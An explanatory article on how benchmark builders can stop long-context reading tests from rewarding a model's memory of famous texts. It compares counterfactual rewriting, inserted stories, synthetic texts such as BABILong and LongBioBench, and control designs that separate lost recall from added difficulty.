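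Novels are safer than Wikipedia articles for counterfactual rewriting because no fact outside the book determines where a character hid a ring. If the rewritten novel says she hid it in the chapel, "in the chapel" is the right answer. Wikipedia articles describe real people and places, so a false statement in one leaves two defensible answers, the article's and the real-world one, unless the tester specifies which to use.

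Current models follow that instruction closely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, each preceded by a single false sentence such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the director was Gus Trikonis). With no instruction about which source to trust, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. On a subset of 100 questions, all five models gave the false answer about 100% of the time when told to use only the document. When the models were told to use their own knowledge, Claude gave the false answer 7.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 6.1%, but DeepSeek V3 still gave it 70.8% of the time.

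Many of these questions were obscure. Without the document, GPT-5.5 answered 62% correctly and Claude 52%, so the models often had no correct answer in memory for the false sentence to contradict. Still, GPT-5.5 accepted the false sentence just as readily on questions it could answer correctly without the document. The models accepted the false answer less often when they had already answered the question earlier in the conversation. In that setup, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 94.6% of the most obscure questions and 71.0% of those about the most popular subjects.

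The older finding that models stick to remembered answers may be partly due to clumsy editing. Jeripity Venkata notes that swapping one name leaves the rest of a passage consistent with the original, so the passage still contains evidence against the new name. In a 2024 experiment with fluently written false passages, models accepted them about 96% of the time. This explanation remains a guess, because the two experiments also used different models and Jeripity Venkata did not vary the quality of the writing.

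These results make it unlikely that most of the drop in LastingBench comes from models rejecting text that contradicts what they remember. DeepSeek V3 lost 30 points on HotpotQA, but in Jeripity Venkata's experiment it accepted a single false sentence about 96% of the time with no special instruction. The LastingBench script that paraphrases questions also includes the instruction to "strictly follow the context". In a long text, a model also has to find the altered sentences and combine them. If it misses them, it may fall back on the answer it remembers, which was right on the original test but is wrong on the rewritten one. A reading test should expose that failure. Jeripity Venkata placed the false sentence directly before the question, though, so the experiment can't show how often 2026 models fall back on memory in a text of 100,000 tokens. Fang and colleagues tested only models from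 2024 and 2025, and there seem to be no results for newer models on the rewritten sets.

How many old answers a model gives will also depend on which facts the test's builder changes. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that contradictory text changed models' answers least when the facts were in dispute or change over time, and that this predicted resistance better than a fact's popularity did. But Jeripity Venkata found that for stable facts, such as a film's director, popularity mattered and the number of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry did not. The same model could therefore give different shares of old answers on two rewritten tests, even if it had seen neither original.

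A builder can avoid much of this ambiguity by changing invented details, such as the ring's hiding place, and searching the whole text for other mentions of the old answer. The instructions should state that the correct answer is the one the text supports. When scoring, the builder should count old answers separately from other mistakes and read some of them to see whether the model overlooked the new sentence or rejected it.

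## What does inserting a new story or new facts rule out?

Counterfactual rewriting changes facts already in the novel, while an insertion adds a new sentence or a whole new story and leaves the original text unchanged. How much an insertion protects a test from contamination depends on what the questions are about.

### One novel, one new story and three questions

Suppose that in the novel, Clara hides her ring in 1912, and in the inserted chapter, Tomas the baker finds a silver key in a loaf of bread in 1920.

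A model that has memorized the novel can still use that memory to answer questions about Clara, but not questions about Tomas, who appears in the inserted story. The question "How many years after Clara's trip did Tomas find the key?" requires a fact from each text. A model that has memorized the year of Clara's trip, 1912, only has to find the year Tomas found the key, 1920, to get the answer of eight.

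The earlier example of a model that recalls 40% of the answers and gets half of the rest by reading shows how much this matters. For the joint question, assume that the model must get both facts right and that its success with one doesn't affect the other.

| Question about | Score without recall | Score with recall |
|---|---|---|
| The new story | 50% | 50% |
| The novel | 50% | 70% |
| Both | 25% | 35% |

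Joint questions require the model to read something, but they don't remove the advantage of remembering the novel. Remembering it raises the score on joint questions by two fifths, the same proportion as on questions about the novel.

The benchmark *PRELUDE* (2025) uses a question of this joint type without inserting anything. The model must decide whether newly written backstories for a novel's supporting characters are consistent with the book. No model can have memorised the backstories, but one that knows the novel well may be able to judge them without rereading it.

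An average over all the questions hides these differences. If a quarter of the questions are about Tomas and the rest are about Clara, the model in the example scores 65%, even though it reads successfully only 50% of the time. XL²Bench has this problem because Ni and colleagues merged the questions about each inserted story with those about the novel.

Questions about a new story also need a closed-book test, since a model may guess the answer without reading the story. For example, a model asked what a character found in a loaf of bread could guess a key, a coin or a ring, because those tend to be what people find in bread in stories.

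### The inserted story must itself be new

To save time, a benchmark builder may insert a published story instead of writing a new one, but the model may already know that story, just as it may know the novel. Ni and colleagues do not name the short stories they inserted in XL²Bench, so readers can't check whether those stories had already been published.

*ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in story worlds, shows how to screen stories for this. Its researchers put every story through five checks on each of the six models they planned to test:

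- The model reads the first 300 words and names the work.
- It fills in a masked character name in a 50-word passage.
- It continues the text word for word from a 60-word extract.
- It predicts the ending from the title and a synopsis of the opening.
- It receives the title, author and place of publication and is asked what it knows of the story.

The researchers reviewed every suspicious result by hand and found no real memorization. Some models had guessed common names, and others had correctly continued the scene headings that scripts repeat. The researchers replaced one story because any model could guess its masked names. They kept stories with conventional endings, which a model can predict without having read the story. Keeping them is reasonable for role play, but anyone building a reading test should drop questions about such endings.

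### An insertion the model can find without reading the novel

In XL²Bench, announcements mark the beginning and end of each inserted story. A model can look for the first announcement, read the few pages that follow and ignore the surrounding novel. A question about the story then tests whether the model can find and read a short story.

Removing the announcement helps only a little if the story still stands out. A medieval baker in a novel about spaceships is easy to find, and the question often contains the words to search for. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) point out in *NOLIMA* that such word matches can make the usual "needle in a haystack" test easier for models, and they built a test that largely avoids them. Hong, Troynikov and Huber quote one of its items in *Context Rot*. The inserted sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question asks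 which character has been to Helsinki, so the model has to know that the museum is there. Hong and colleagues report that 72.4% of the test's items need such outside knowledge. The test therefore blocks a simple word search but depends partly on what the model learned in training, although this is general knowledge and not memory of the surrounding text.

A model that has memorised part of the novel may also find a fact inserted there more easily, as *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes. To a model that knows *Pride and Prejudice* nearly by heart, a paragraph about Tomas would be the only unfamiliar one. The paper doesn't test this, but it is a good reason to choose an obscure host novel even when all the questions are about the new story.

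### BABILong: simple facts scattered through old books

Some test builders insert separate sentences instead of a story. *In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack* (2024) introduced the best-known test of this type, and Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024) expanded it in *BABILong*. They started from bAbI, a set of 20 simple reasoning tasks in which a program moves characters and objects between places. The program generates sentences such as "Mary travelled to the office" and questions such as "Where is Mary?" Kuratov and colleagues scattered these sentences, in order, among the sentences of old public-domain books from the PG19 collection. The released versions run to 10 million tokens.

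A model can't answer from its memory of the books, because a program invented Mary's movements. Kuratov and colleagues call such generated tests immune to leakage. This is true when the facts are freshly generated, but a model can still guess because bAbI uses few names and objects.

Kuratov and colleagues tested 34 models and counted 85% accuracy as satisfactory. With one relevant fact, most models reached this only up to 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B reached it up to 16,000, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and the largest Qwen 2.5 model up to 64,000. When the answer required two facts, no model reached 85% once any book text surrounded them. They conclude that popular models use only 10 to 20% of their context windows effectively.

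Even with no book text, median accuracy was 99% for one fact, 64% for two and 38% for three. A low score on the three-fact task in a long book is therefore weak evidence of trouble with long texts unless the score on the short version is given next to it. *Voltic* (2026), which used the short versions to test a new memory design, warns that the released questions are not fully matched across lengths, so part of a difference between lengths may come from different questions.

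The inserted sentences stand out from the nineteenth-century prose around them. Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that bAbI's small vocabulary lets a model trained on the task learn which words mark the inserted facts. This may be why models with only about 137 million weights did so well after such training. One kept working on inputs of up to 50 million tokens, and it is implausible that a model this small understood that much fiction.

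Finding the right sentences can still take more than a word search. Suppose one sentence says Mary picked up the milk and the next says she walked to the hallway. The question "Where is the milk?" matches only the first sentence, but the answer depends on both. Kuratov and colleagues tested a retrieval program that gives the model only the sentences most similar to the question. It reached about 60% on one-fact questions but did worse than random guessing on questions with two or three facts. Xia later compared retrieved passages with the full text for three models, using 200 BABILong examples of up to about 4,000 tokens. All three did better with the full text, though the confidence intervals overlapped.

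Some models score poorly on BABILong even after training on it. In *LUCID* (2026), trained models with standard attention (the usual mechanism for relating words in a text) averaged about 14% at 32,000 tokens and almost zero at 128,000. Models with a redesigned form of attention stayed between 21% and 25%. These were research models, and nobody appears to have published BABILong scores for the leading models of 2026.

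### LongBioBench: a text made entirely of invented people

Yang and colleagues avoided the mismatch between the inserted facts and their surroundings by inventing the surroundings too. Every text in their benchmark, LongBioBench, consists of short biographies of fictional people. A program builds each person's name from lists of 100 first names, 100 middle names and 100 surnames, then assigns a birth date, birthplace, hobby, university, subject and city of work. Fixed templates turn these details into six sentences. A text of 128,000 tokens contains about 1,250 biographies, and the model might have to give one person's hobby.

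Neither the question nor the rest of the text gives the model anything to recall. Yang and colleagues checked this with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and both failed when they weren't given the text. Most models were nearly perfect on almost all the tasks at 2,000 tokens, so the drops on longer texts came mainly from the length.

The LongBioBench evaluation covered 18 models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o and two Qwen2.5 models scored above 85% on tasks that involved finding information, but the best score on the reasoning tasks was 66.5%, even though some were as simple as ranking people by age. There appear to be no LongBioBench results for 2026 models.

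To test whether the matching surroundings mattered, Yang and colleagues put the same biographies into essays by Paul Graham. They report that when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M had to find a single fact, it scored 7.9% lower among other biographies than in the essays. The gap grew to 28.3% and 88.9% on harder tasks. They conclude that models use the mismatch between the biographies and the essays as a shortcut.

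However, the experiment changed two things at once. A biography in an essay is out of place, and the essay also contains few or no other hobbies that a model could confuse with the right one. Among 1,250 biographies, the model has to pick out the right hobby from over a thousand others. Yang and colleagues found in a separate experiment that scores fell sharply as more people in the text had the attribute in question, so the number of similar details alone could explain much of the gap.

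Hong and colleagues at Chroma, which sells search software for AI systems, came closer to testing the mismatch alone. They hid sentences about writing advice and sentences about search technology in both Paul Graham's essays and scientific papers. Models found the off-topic sentences considerably more easily in the essays, but the topic made hardly any difference in the papers. The mismatch can evidently make an insertion easier to find, but two sets of texts are too few to show how often it does.

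LongBioBench gets its control by using 1,200 biographies in fixed wording, which leaves out much of what a novel contains, such as a plot and characters who change their minds. Yang and colleagues defend the benchmark by comparing it with HELMET, a collection of more realistic tasks. Across 12 models, LongBioBench scores had a correlation of 0.853 with HELMET scores, compared with 0.559 for RULER, another artificial test. This supports using LongBioBench to rank models, but a high score doesn't show that a model can follow a novel.

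### LV-Eval: more documents and confusing facts

LV-Eval replaces key words to reduce recall and inserts material to make the test harder. Yuan and colleagues mixed the documents needed for each question with unrelated ones until the text reached 16,000, 32,000, 64,000, 128,000 or 256,000 words (characters in Chinese). Each question and its answer stay the same at all five lengths, so the 1,729 questions give 8,645 texts. For most of the datasets, the extra documents come from unused questions in the same source.

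In six of the eleven datasets, they also inserted confusing facts. GPT-4 used the question and answer to write two statements similar to the real fact. Two annotators then spent three days reviewing 557 confusing facts and correcting them where needed. One draft called Albert Einstein an Italian astronomer, which contradicted the original text, so an annotator changed it to "Albert Beverley was an Italian astronomer". The annotators also revised statements that were too unlike the real fact to confuse anyone. The program then inserted each statement at a random point between two sentences.

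On 101 English questions with 16,000 words of text, the confusing facts lowered ChatGLM3-6B's score from 41.46 to 31.97. The other models in the comparison lost between 0.5 and 4.9 points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be more easily confused, but the weaker ones had fewer points to lose. ChatGLM3-6B lost 23% of its score, slightly less than LongChat-7B (24%) and Yi-6B (28%). On questions that combine several Wikipedia articles, the confusing facts made little difference, and Yi-6B's score rose from 30.71 to 33.32.

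Neither the extra documents nor the confusing facts stop a model from answering from memory. The clearest evidence comes from the test with a single fact hidden in long books, where the question is who is widely regarded as the founder of modern physics. The original answer was Einstein, which a model could give from memory. Replacing the key terms changed the answer to Ludwig Beethoven.

| | Original | Confusing facts only | Replaced terms only | Both |
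|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongChat-7B, English, 16,000 words | 65.48 | 56.92 | 42.25 | 9.22 |
| LongChat-7B, English, 256,000 words | 85.75 | 73.70 | 7.00 | 6.00 |
| ChatGLM3-6B, Chinese, 16,000 characters | 63.19 | 81.58 | 91.83 | 0 |

At 256,000 words, where LongChat seldom received the fact at all, it still scored 73.70 with the confusing facts in place.

At 16,000 words, the two changes together lowered scores far more than either did alone, probably because a model that already knows who Einstein was can dismiss a rival to him. When the text credits Beethoven instead, that knowledge doesn't help, and the model has to compare the two sentences carefully. In the Chinese version with both changes, a Llama 3 8B model always answered "David Beckham". That name came from an inserted confusing fact, so the error was a reading failure. The question was still answerable, since Qwen2.5-72B scored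 83.

Later results on the English version with both changes suggest that the replacement still worked on slightly newer models. *EpMAN* (Chaudhury, Das and colleagues, 2025) tested Mistral-7B, which has a context window of about 32,000 tokens. It scored 41.0 at 64,000 words, 22.5 at 128,000 and 11.5 at 256,000. The window holds roughly 50%, 25% and 12.5% of these texts, and the scores are a little below those shares, as one would expect from a model that can answer only when it receives the fact. The paper's own system, which selects relevant chunks of a text before answering, scored about 80 at both 16,000 and 256,000 words.

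Newer tests make the competing material harder still. In *Haystack Engineering*, Li, Fu and colleagues filled their texts with the Wikipedia passages that search programs ranked as most relevant, and the scores of ten models fell significantly as the texts grew longer. Such passages are much closer than random documents to what a model handles in practice. But they leave the facts behind the questions unchanged, so a model that remembers an answer can ignore the passages.

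## How can one tell that a rewrite removed recall and did not just make the test harder?

As in the translation example, a lower score after any other kind of rewrite can mean that the model recalls less or that it understands the text less well.

The earlier model recalls 40% of the answers, reads half of the rest correctly and scores 70%. A rewrite that removes all recall without making the text harder to read lowers the score to 50%. A clumsier rewrite might leave half the recall in place (r = 0.2) and garble the text enough to lower reading success to 40% (c = 0.4). The score is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. Someone who sees only the two scores, 50% and 52%, would think the rewrites worked about equally well.

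Researchers still draw conclusions from such drops, although a changed task can also be harder for a model that has never seen the original. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that frontier models scored 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points lower after small changes to familiar coding tasks, and cites this as a sign that the models may overfit to particular benchmarks. That may well be right, especially as the paper also shows models reproducing complete test questions and reference answers.

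A score that stays the same after a rewrite is also ambiguous, because the model may not have been recalling the test in the first place. *Olmo 3* (2025) compared matched training runs with and without leaked test data. Removing the leaks substantially lowered some scores, including those on two reading tests, DROP and SQuAD. On a set of programming problems, the model scored close to zero with or without the leaks.

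### Early tests of rewriting

To separate lost recall from added difficulty, a researcher needs to run a contaminated model and a clean model on both the original test and the rewrite. The clean model's drop in score shows how much harder the rewrite is. For XL²Bench, Ni and colleagues ran only one model on both the original and rewritten novels, so they had two of the four scores needed.

*CLEAN-EVAL* (2023) is an early method for rewriting short test questions. A language model paraphrased each question and translated it into another language and back, and a filter discarded versions whose meaning had changed. *CLEAN-EVAL* then used the remaining version least similar to the original. To imitate contamination, it showed text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model, a test question with its answer just before asking the same question. In the comparison condition, the example shown first came from another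 part of the dataset.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the model scored 73.7% with the leaked example, 59.0% without it, and 57.0% when the researchers leaked the original question but asked the rewritten one. Here the rewrite seems to have removed the advantage from the leak. On COPA, a test about causes and effects, the leaked example raised the score only from 90% to 92%, but rewriting the question lowered it to 75%. On 10 of the 18 language-understanding datasets, the model scored lower on the rewritten questions than on the original questions without the leak.

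Removing a 2-point advantage can't lower the score by 17 points, so the COPA rewrites were probably harder, or some of them were wrong. But the rewrites may also have disrupted recall that predates the leak. The researchers call their comparison condition only "possibly" uncontaminated, and note that GPT-3's developers had found every COPA question in the training data. The missing fourth score, for the rewritten questions without the leaked example, would have helped.

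On SST2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, the model scored 78% on rewritten questions that had passed the filter and 56% on questions rewritten without it. With two possible answers, 56% is close to guessing. Someone who looked only at the drop in score would have thought the unfiltered rewrite removed far more recall.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured all four scores in *Inference-Time Decontamination*. They trained Llama 2 7B on half the test questions from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A detector flagged questions whose wording the model predicted suspiciously well, and GPT-4 rewrote these up to three times, stopping once the detector no longer flagged them. In the maths problems, GPT-4 changed the story but kept the numbers (eggs might become candies). In MMLU, it reworded the question and the options. The researchers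 also gave the same rewritten questions to the original Llama 2. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, rewritten | MMLU sample, original | MMLU sample, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before this training | 12.6 | 13.3 | 45.7 | 44.0 |
| Llama 2 after this training | 40.1 | 30.9 | 87.5 | 70.9 |

After the rewrites, the trained model lost 9.2 points on GSM8K and 16.6 on MMLU, while the original model gained 0.7 on GSM8K and lost 1.7 on MMLU. If the rewrites changed the difficulty equally for both models, losing recall lowered the trained model's scores by 9.9 and 14.9 points.

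The comparison also shows that the trained model kept about 64% of its lead on both benchmarks after the rewrite. The lead fell from 27.5 to 17.6 points on GSM8K and from 41.8 to 26.9 points on MMLU. Part of it was skill, since the training also raised scores by 6 to 8 points on the half of the questions that the model had not seen. Even after subtracting this gain, more than half of the lead remained. One reason is that the detector flagged only 63% of the leaked GSM8K questions and 79% of the leaked MMLU questions, so the rest kept their original wording.

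However, the original Llama 2's GSM8K score is weak evidence about difficulty. The model solved only about one problem in eight, so its score had little room to fall even if the rewrites had made the problems much harder. Its MMLU score of 45.7% is better evidence because it is well above the 25% expected from guessing.

Zhu and colleagues applied their method to a released model, Phi-3-mini, and its score on the MMLU sample fell from 73.3% to 68.4%. They had only these two scores to compare, because nobody outside Microsoft has a copy of Phi-3-mini trained without MMLU. They acknowledge that they can't assess the correction accurately without the training data.

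### Fidelity and contamination resistance

Sun and colleagues extended the four-score design to 10 models, 5 benchmarks and 20 ways of rewriting. They also compared results question by question, because averages can hide changes that cancel out.

Besides MMLU and GSM8K, the benchmarks were ARC-Challenge (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and RepliQA (questions about invented documents). Sixteen of the 20 types of rewrite were meant to keep the question's meaning. They included adding typos, replacing words with synonyms, translating into Chinese or French, reordering the answer options, and combinations of such changes. In the other four, a language model wrote a new question related to the old one.

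The researchers checked 14 open-weight models for contamination in three ways. They tested whether each model assigned unusually high probability to even the least predictable words of the test questions, whether it assigned higher probability to the questions in their published order than in a shuffled one, and whether it could fill in a wrong answer option that they had masked. They dropped the four models that failed at least one check on at least one benchmark.

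The remaining ten may still be partly contaminated. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found 27.7% of MMLU's questions and 32.6% of ARC-Challenge's in a single large web corpus, so most recent models have probably seen some of them.

Next, the researchers contaminated each model themselves. For mild contamination, they mixed three copies of the benchmark with 20,000 general instructions and trained the model on the mixture once. For intensive contamination, they trained the model three times on the benchmark alone. They confirmed that scores on the benchmark usually rose substantially and that the models kept their general abilities.

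They marked each answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, which gives a row of marks for every combination of model and test. The normalised Hamming distance H between two rows is the share of questions on which the marks differ. Their two measures are

Fidelity = 1 − H(clean model on the original, clean model on the rewrite)

Resistance = 1 − H(clean model on the rewrite, contaminated model on the rewrite)

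Fidelity is high if the rewrite leaves the clean model's result on each question unchanged. Contamination resistance is high if training on the original test makes no difference to the results on the rewrite. Both are 1 for a perfect rewrite. Here is an invented test with five questions:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, original | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
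| Clean model, rewrite | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Contaminated model, rewrite | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 80% |

The clean model scores 60% on both versions, so the rewrite seems not to have changed the difficulty. But its marks on the two versions differ on questions 2 and 4, because the rewrite made one harder and the other easier. H is therefore 2/5 and fidelity is 0.6. The two models' marks on the rewrite differ only on question 2, so resistance is 0.8.

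Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently when asked again. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) ran a clean Llama 2 model on GSM8K twice, drawing one answer per question each time. The marks differed on 19% of the questions, so a fidelity of 0.81 could mean that the rewrite had no effect. With 50 answers per question in each run, the average difference in the share of correct answers fell to about 4 percentage points. A test builder who uses single answers should at least run the original test twice and report how well the two runs agree.

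### What the twenty rewrites achieved

The table shows fidelity and resistance under mild contamination for some of the rewrites, averaged over the ten models.

| | MMLU fidelity | MMLU resistance | RepliQA fidelity | RepliQA resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrite | 1.000 | 0.882 | 1.000 | 0.709 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.773 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.995 | 0.710 |
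| Translation into French | 0.801 | 0.888 | 0.965 | 0.954 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.962 | 0.966 |

None of the sixteen meaning-preserving rewrites had significantly higher resistance than no rewrite on all the benchmarks. On MMLU, Chinese translation did not improve resistance, and it changed the clean models' results on almost a quarter of the questions. A combination of six changes produced a tiny but statistically significant improvement in resistance, to 0.901, but lowered fidelity to 0.686. In Sun and colleagues' tests, versions of two earlier methods, Clean-Eval and inference-time decontamination, reached resistances of 0.886 and 0.899.

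The four rewrites that produced new questions resisted contamination better, with scores between 0.912 and 0.971 on MMLU, but their fidelity was below 0.7. One, for example, turned a question about the products of a chemical reaction into a question about how that reaction compares with others of its kind. The six-part combination was meant to keep the meaning, but it added the United States to the question "At what age can you vote?", which made the original answer incorrect.

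Resistance is also an imperfect measure of recall because a contaminated model's answers can change for reasons unrelated to memory, and a change from right to wrong lowers resistance as much as a change from wrong to right. On the original MMLU questions, mild contamination raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 points, but 11.8% of answers switched between right and wrong. About 9.4% of answers therefore went from wrong to right and 2.4% from right to wrong. Recall of the correct answers can't explain the second group. The 20,000 general instructions in the training mixture may have caused some of these changes, since the clean model was not trained on them.

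*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) avoids that problem by giving the clean model additional training too, on the same number of samples but without any test questions. The remaining difference between the two models is therefore much easier to attribute to the leak.

### Why translation looked almost perfect on RepliQA

Chinese translation raised resistance on RepliQA from 0.709 to 0.966 and kept fidelity at 0.962. This would probably be the study's most encouraging result for anyone building a reading test if the models had been given the documents that RepliQA's questions are about, but Sun and colleagues apparently left them out. The prompt template in their appendix contains only the question and any answer options. Yi-1.5-34B also gained 92.9 percentage points from intensive contamination, so it can't have answered more than about 7% of the questions correctly before, and it would surely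 have done better with the documents.

RepliQA was therefore a closed-book test about invented facts, and a clean model gets nearly every question wrong. It also does so after any rewrite, so fidelity is close to 1 regardless of the rewrite. If the clean model answers 3% of the original questions correctly, a rewrite that turned every question into nonsense would have a fidelity of 0.97 and a resistance of 1.

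Hou and colleagues found a similar flaw in ways of judging a different remedy, which suppresses memorised answers while the model is writing. They added an absurd method that makes the model fail every question. Under a measure that gave each question equal weight, this method scored higher than two of the four real ones, because the clean model also got most answers wrong. It ranked last once the researchers grouped the questions by how often the clean model solved them and gave each group equal weight. The same precaution would work for rewrites, whose builders could report fidelity separately for the questions that the clean model answered correctly on the original test.

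The RepliQA result is still evidence about recall. Contamination changed the marks on 29% of the original questions but on only about 3% of those translated into Chinese. A model that had briefly trained on an invented fact in English could rarely produce it when asked in Chinese. This loss is much larger than the fifth to two fifths that Bajpai and colleagues found for facts from Wikipedia. A fact that appeared three times in training is probably tied more closely to its wording than one that appeared in hundreds of places, as the plot of *Pride and Prejudice* did.

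Translation may have had so little effect on MMLU because the test is multiple choice, and a vague memory is often enough to pick the right option. Many of the questions are also about widely known facts, so the models could already answer them in Chinese.

These experiments can't settle whether rewriting a novel works. The models had between 3 and 34 billion weights, most of the questions were short, and nobody replaced names throughout a long text or inserted a story. The models had also trained on questions and answers, which is a different kind of contamination from training on the novel. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) treats leaked source documents as a separate problem, since keeping the questions private doesn't solve it. To measure resistance for a reading test, a researcher would have to train a model on an unpublished novel and some summaries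 of it, then test the model on a rewritten version. Nobody appears to have done this, or to have repeated the twenty-rewrite comparison on the leading models of 2026.

### Recall that survives a paraphrase

A later experiment supports the finding that rewording does little to remove recall. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, trained four models from different families on the exact wording of a hundred GSM8K problems, using four random seeds. Compared with problems that were not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on unseen paraphrases.

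Comparing only the original problems with the paraphrases shows a difference of about 6 points, which might suggest that the models were nearly free of contamination. The researchers estimate that this comparison misses 76% of the advantage (95% interval: 50% to 113%). The interval is wide, but even at its lower end, half the advantage carries over to the paraphrases.

A drop in score therefore overstates the lost recall if the rewrite is harder, and it does not measure the recall that survives. The overstatement can be large. Opoku and Banahene cite an analysis by Xiao and Cheng (2026) in which clean models, which had no recall to lose, scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

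### Using an unseen novel in place of a clean model

It is hard to find a clean model, one that wasn't trained on the test text, when the text is a famous novel. Every large model has probably been trained on *Pride and Prejudice*, and a small model trained without it might be too poor at reading comprehension to be a useful comparison. A test builder can instead keep the same model and apply the same rewrite to a novel that the model can't have been trained on, as an unseen-text control. If the score on that novel falls, the rewrite has made the text harder, since there was no recall to remove.

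Suppose replacing the names in a famous novel lowers a model's score by 20 points, and doing the same to an unpublished novel lowers it by 8. If the new names make both novels harder to read by the same amount, about 12 of the 20 points come from lost recall.

Opoku and Banahene use the same logic for short questions, with a private set of problems as the control. They write the observed difference between original and rewrite as the sum of an effect of earlier exposure and an effect of rewriting. They allow the rewriting effect to differ between the private set and the public benchmark by up to a stated amount, ρ. With ρ set at 5 points, the estimate of lost recall in the novel example ranges from 7 to 17 points, before any allowance for sampling error. Nobody can measure ρ directly, so they report their conclusions for several values.

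The subtraction also leaves out the recall that survives the rewrite. The effect of this can be calculated from the formula for the score. Suppose again that the model recalls 40% of the answers about the famous novel and none about the unpublished one, and that its reading success is 50% for both. The rewrite lowers its reading success to 40% for both.

| The rewrite removes | Famous novel | Unseen novel | Difference between the drops | Lead that remains |
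|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recall | 70% → 40% | 50% → 40% | 20 points | 0 points |
| Half the recall | 70% → 52% | 50% → 40% | 8 points | 12 points |
| No recall | 70% → 64% | 50% → 40% | −4 points | 24 points |

In the last row, the score on the famous novel falls less than the score on the unseen one, because a model that recalls an answer isn't affected by harder reading. In general, with r′ and c′ for recall and reading success after the rewrite, the difference between the drops is

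r(1 − c) − r′(1 − c′)

The first term is the number of points recall added to the original score, and the second is the number it still adds after the rewrite. A small difference can therefore mean that there was little recall to begin with or that most of it survived. The last column helps distinguish these cases, because if the two novels are equally hard to read, any lead the famous one still has after the rewrite comes from recall.

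The two texts must be equally difficult, and the rewrite must affect both in the same way. Both conditions are hard to meet. A find-and-replace program may do more damage to a nineteenth-century novel full of titles and nicknames than to a modern one with three characters. A translator may handle contemporary prose better than Victorian prose. The two novels' scores also need similar room to fall, because a model that can answer only 10% of the questions about the unseen novel can't lose 20 points on it.

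*Learned or Memorized?* (2026) shows how hard it is to find a good match. To illustrate the effect of memorisation, it introduces random errors into two texts and has GPT-4o complete them. Performance fell abruptly on a Shakespeare poem that the model had memorised and gradually on a BBC text too recent to have been in its training data. Memorisation may explain the difference, but so may the type of text, since modern news prose is probably easier than old verse to continue from a damaged beginning.

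Some rewrites can mislead a model that remembers the original text. After a counterfactual rewrite, for example, the model may still give the old answer about a famous novel, which can't happen with a novel it has never seen. The extra drop in score on the famous novel then combines points the model used to get from recall with points it now loses because it remembers the original. Counting the old answers separately shows how often the model makes this mistake.

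The control text must also be unseen. A novel published last month may be a sequel with familiar characters, or reviews may already describe its plot. An unpublished manuscript is safest, and closed-book questions or the checks used for ANIMASK can confirm that the model can't recall it. For translation, da Silva and Eicher's articles, which postdate the models' training data, came close to such a control.

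One pair of novels with a hundred questions each is not enough. In the example with drops of 20 and 8 points, suppose the rewrite turns 26 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right on the famous novel, and 14 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right on the unseen one. The 95% interval for the 12-point difference is about 13 points either way, so it includes zero. With 400 questions each, it shrinks to about 7 points either way. Even that is too narrow, because questions about the same novel aren't independent. If the rewriting program gives the heroine two names, it can make twenty questions confusing at once. Several novels of each kind with fewer questions per novel would be better than two novels with hundreds.

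Angulo and colleagues recommend that researchers choose their changes to a test before scoring it, then report the scores on both versions with intervals. They call a difference beyond chance "evidence, not proof". This standard also makes sense for rewritten novels, because a test builder who tries six rewrites and keeps the one with the biggest drop in score may have picked the one that damaged the text most.

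### Closed-book questions on both versions

A closed-book run on the original questions gives a rough value for r, and a second run on the rewritten questions shows whether the model can still answer them without the text. If it can, either the rewrite did not remove recall or the questions are easy to guess. A low score on the second run is weaker evidence that recall is gone, particularly after renaming, because the rewritten novel may trigger recall that the questions alone do not.

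A builder can get around this by supplying the rewritten novel without the passages that contain the answer. A model that still answers "in the lighthouse" must have remembered it, guessed it or inferred it from the rest of the book. LV-Eval's longest texts accidentally had a similar effect because they exceeded LongChat-7B's context window. Repeating the test with a novel the model has not seen, again without the answer passages, would show how often guessing and inference succeed.

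### Is the question harder, or only the long text?

If rewriting makes an unseen novel harder, the builder can look for the cause by giving the model only the page or two that contain the answer. If the score falls there too, the rewrite has probably damaged the sentences or the question. If it falls only with the full novel, the model is having trouble finding the passage or connecting it with others, as might happen if a character has a different name in each chapter.

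Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, used short texts in a similar way to separate reading ability from the ability to cope with length. They first tried to remove prior knowledge, by dropping any question on which a model scored above a threshold without the text. Then they measured each model's base ability B, its average score on texts of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, and compared it with the score S on longer ones:

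LongScore = (S − B) / B

Qwen2.5-14B lost a larger share of its base score on the longer texts than Llama 3.1 8B did, although its average there was higher. Qwen fell from a base of 59.1 to an average of 40.7, a loss of about 31%, and Llama fell from 44.0 to 36.3, a loss of about 17%.

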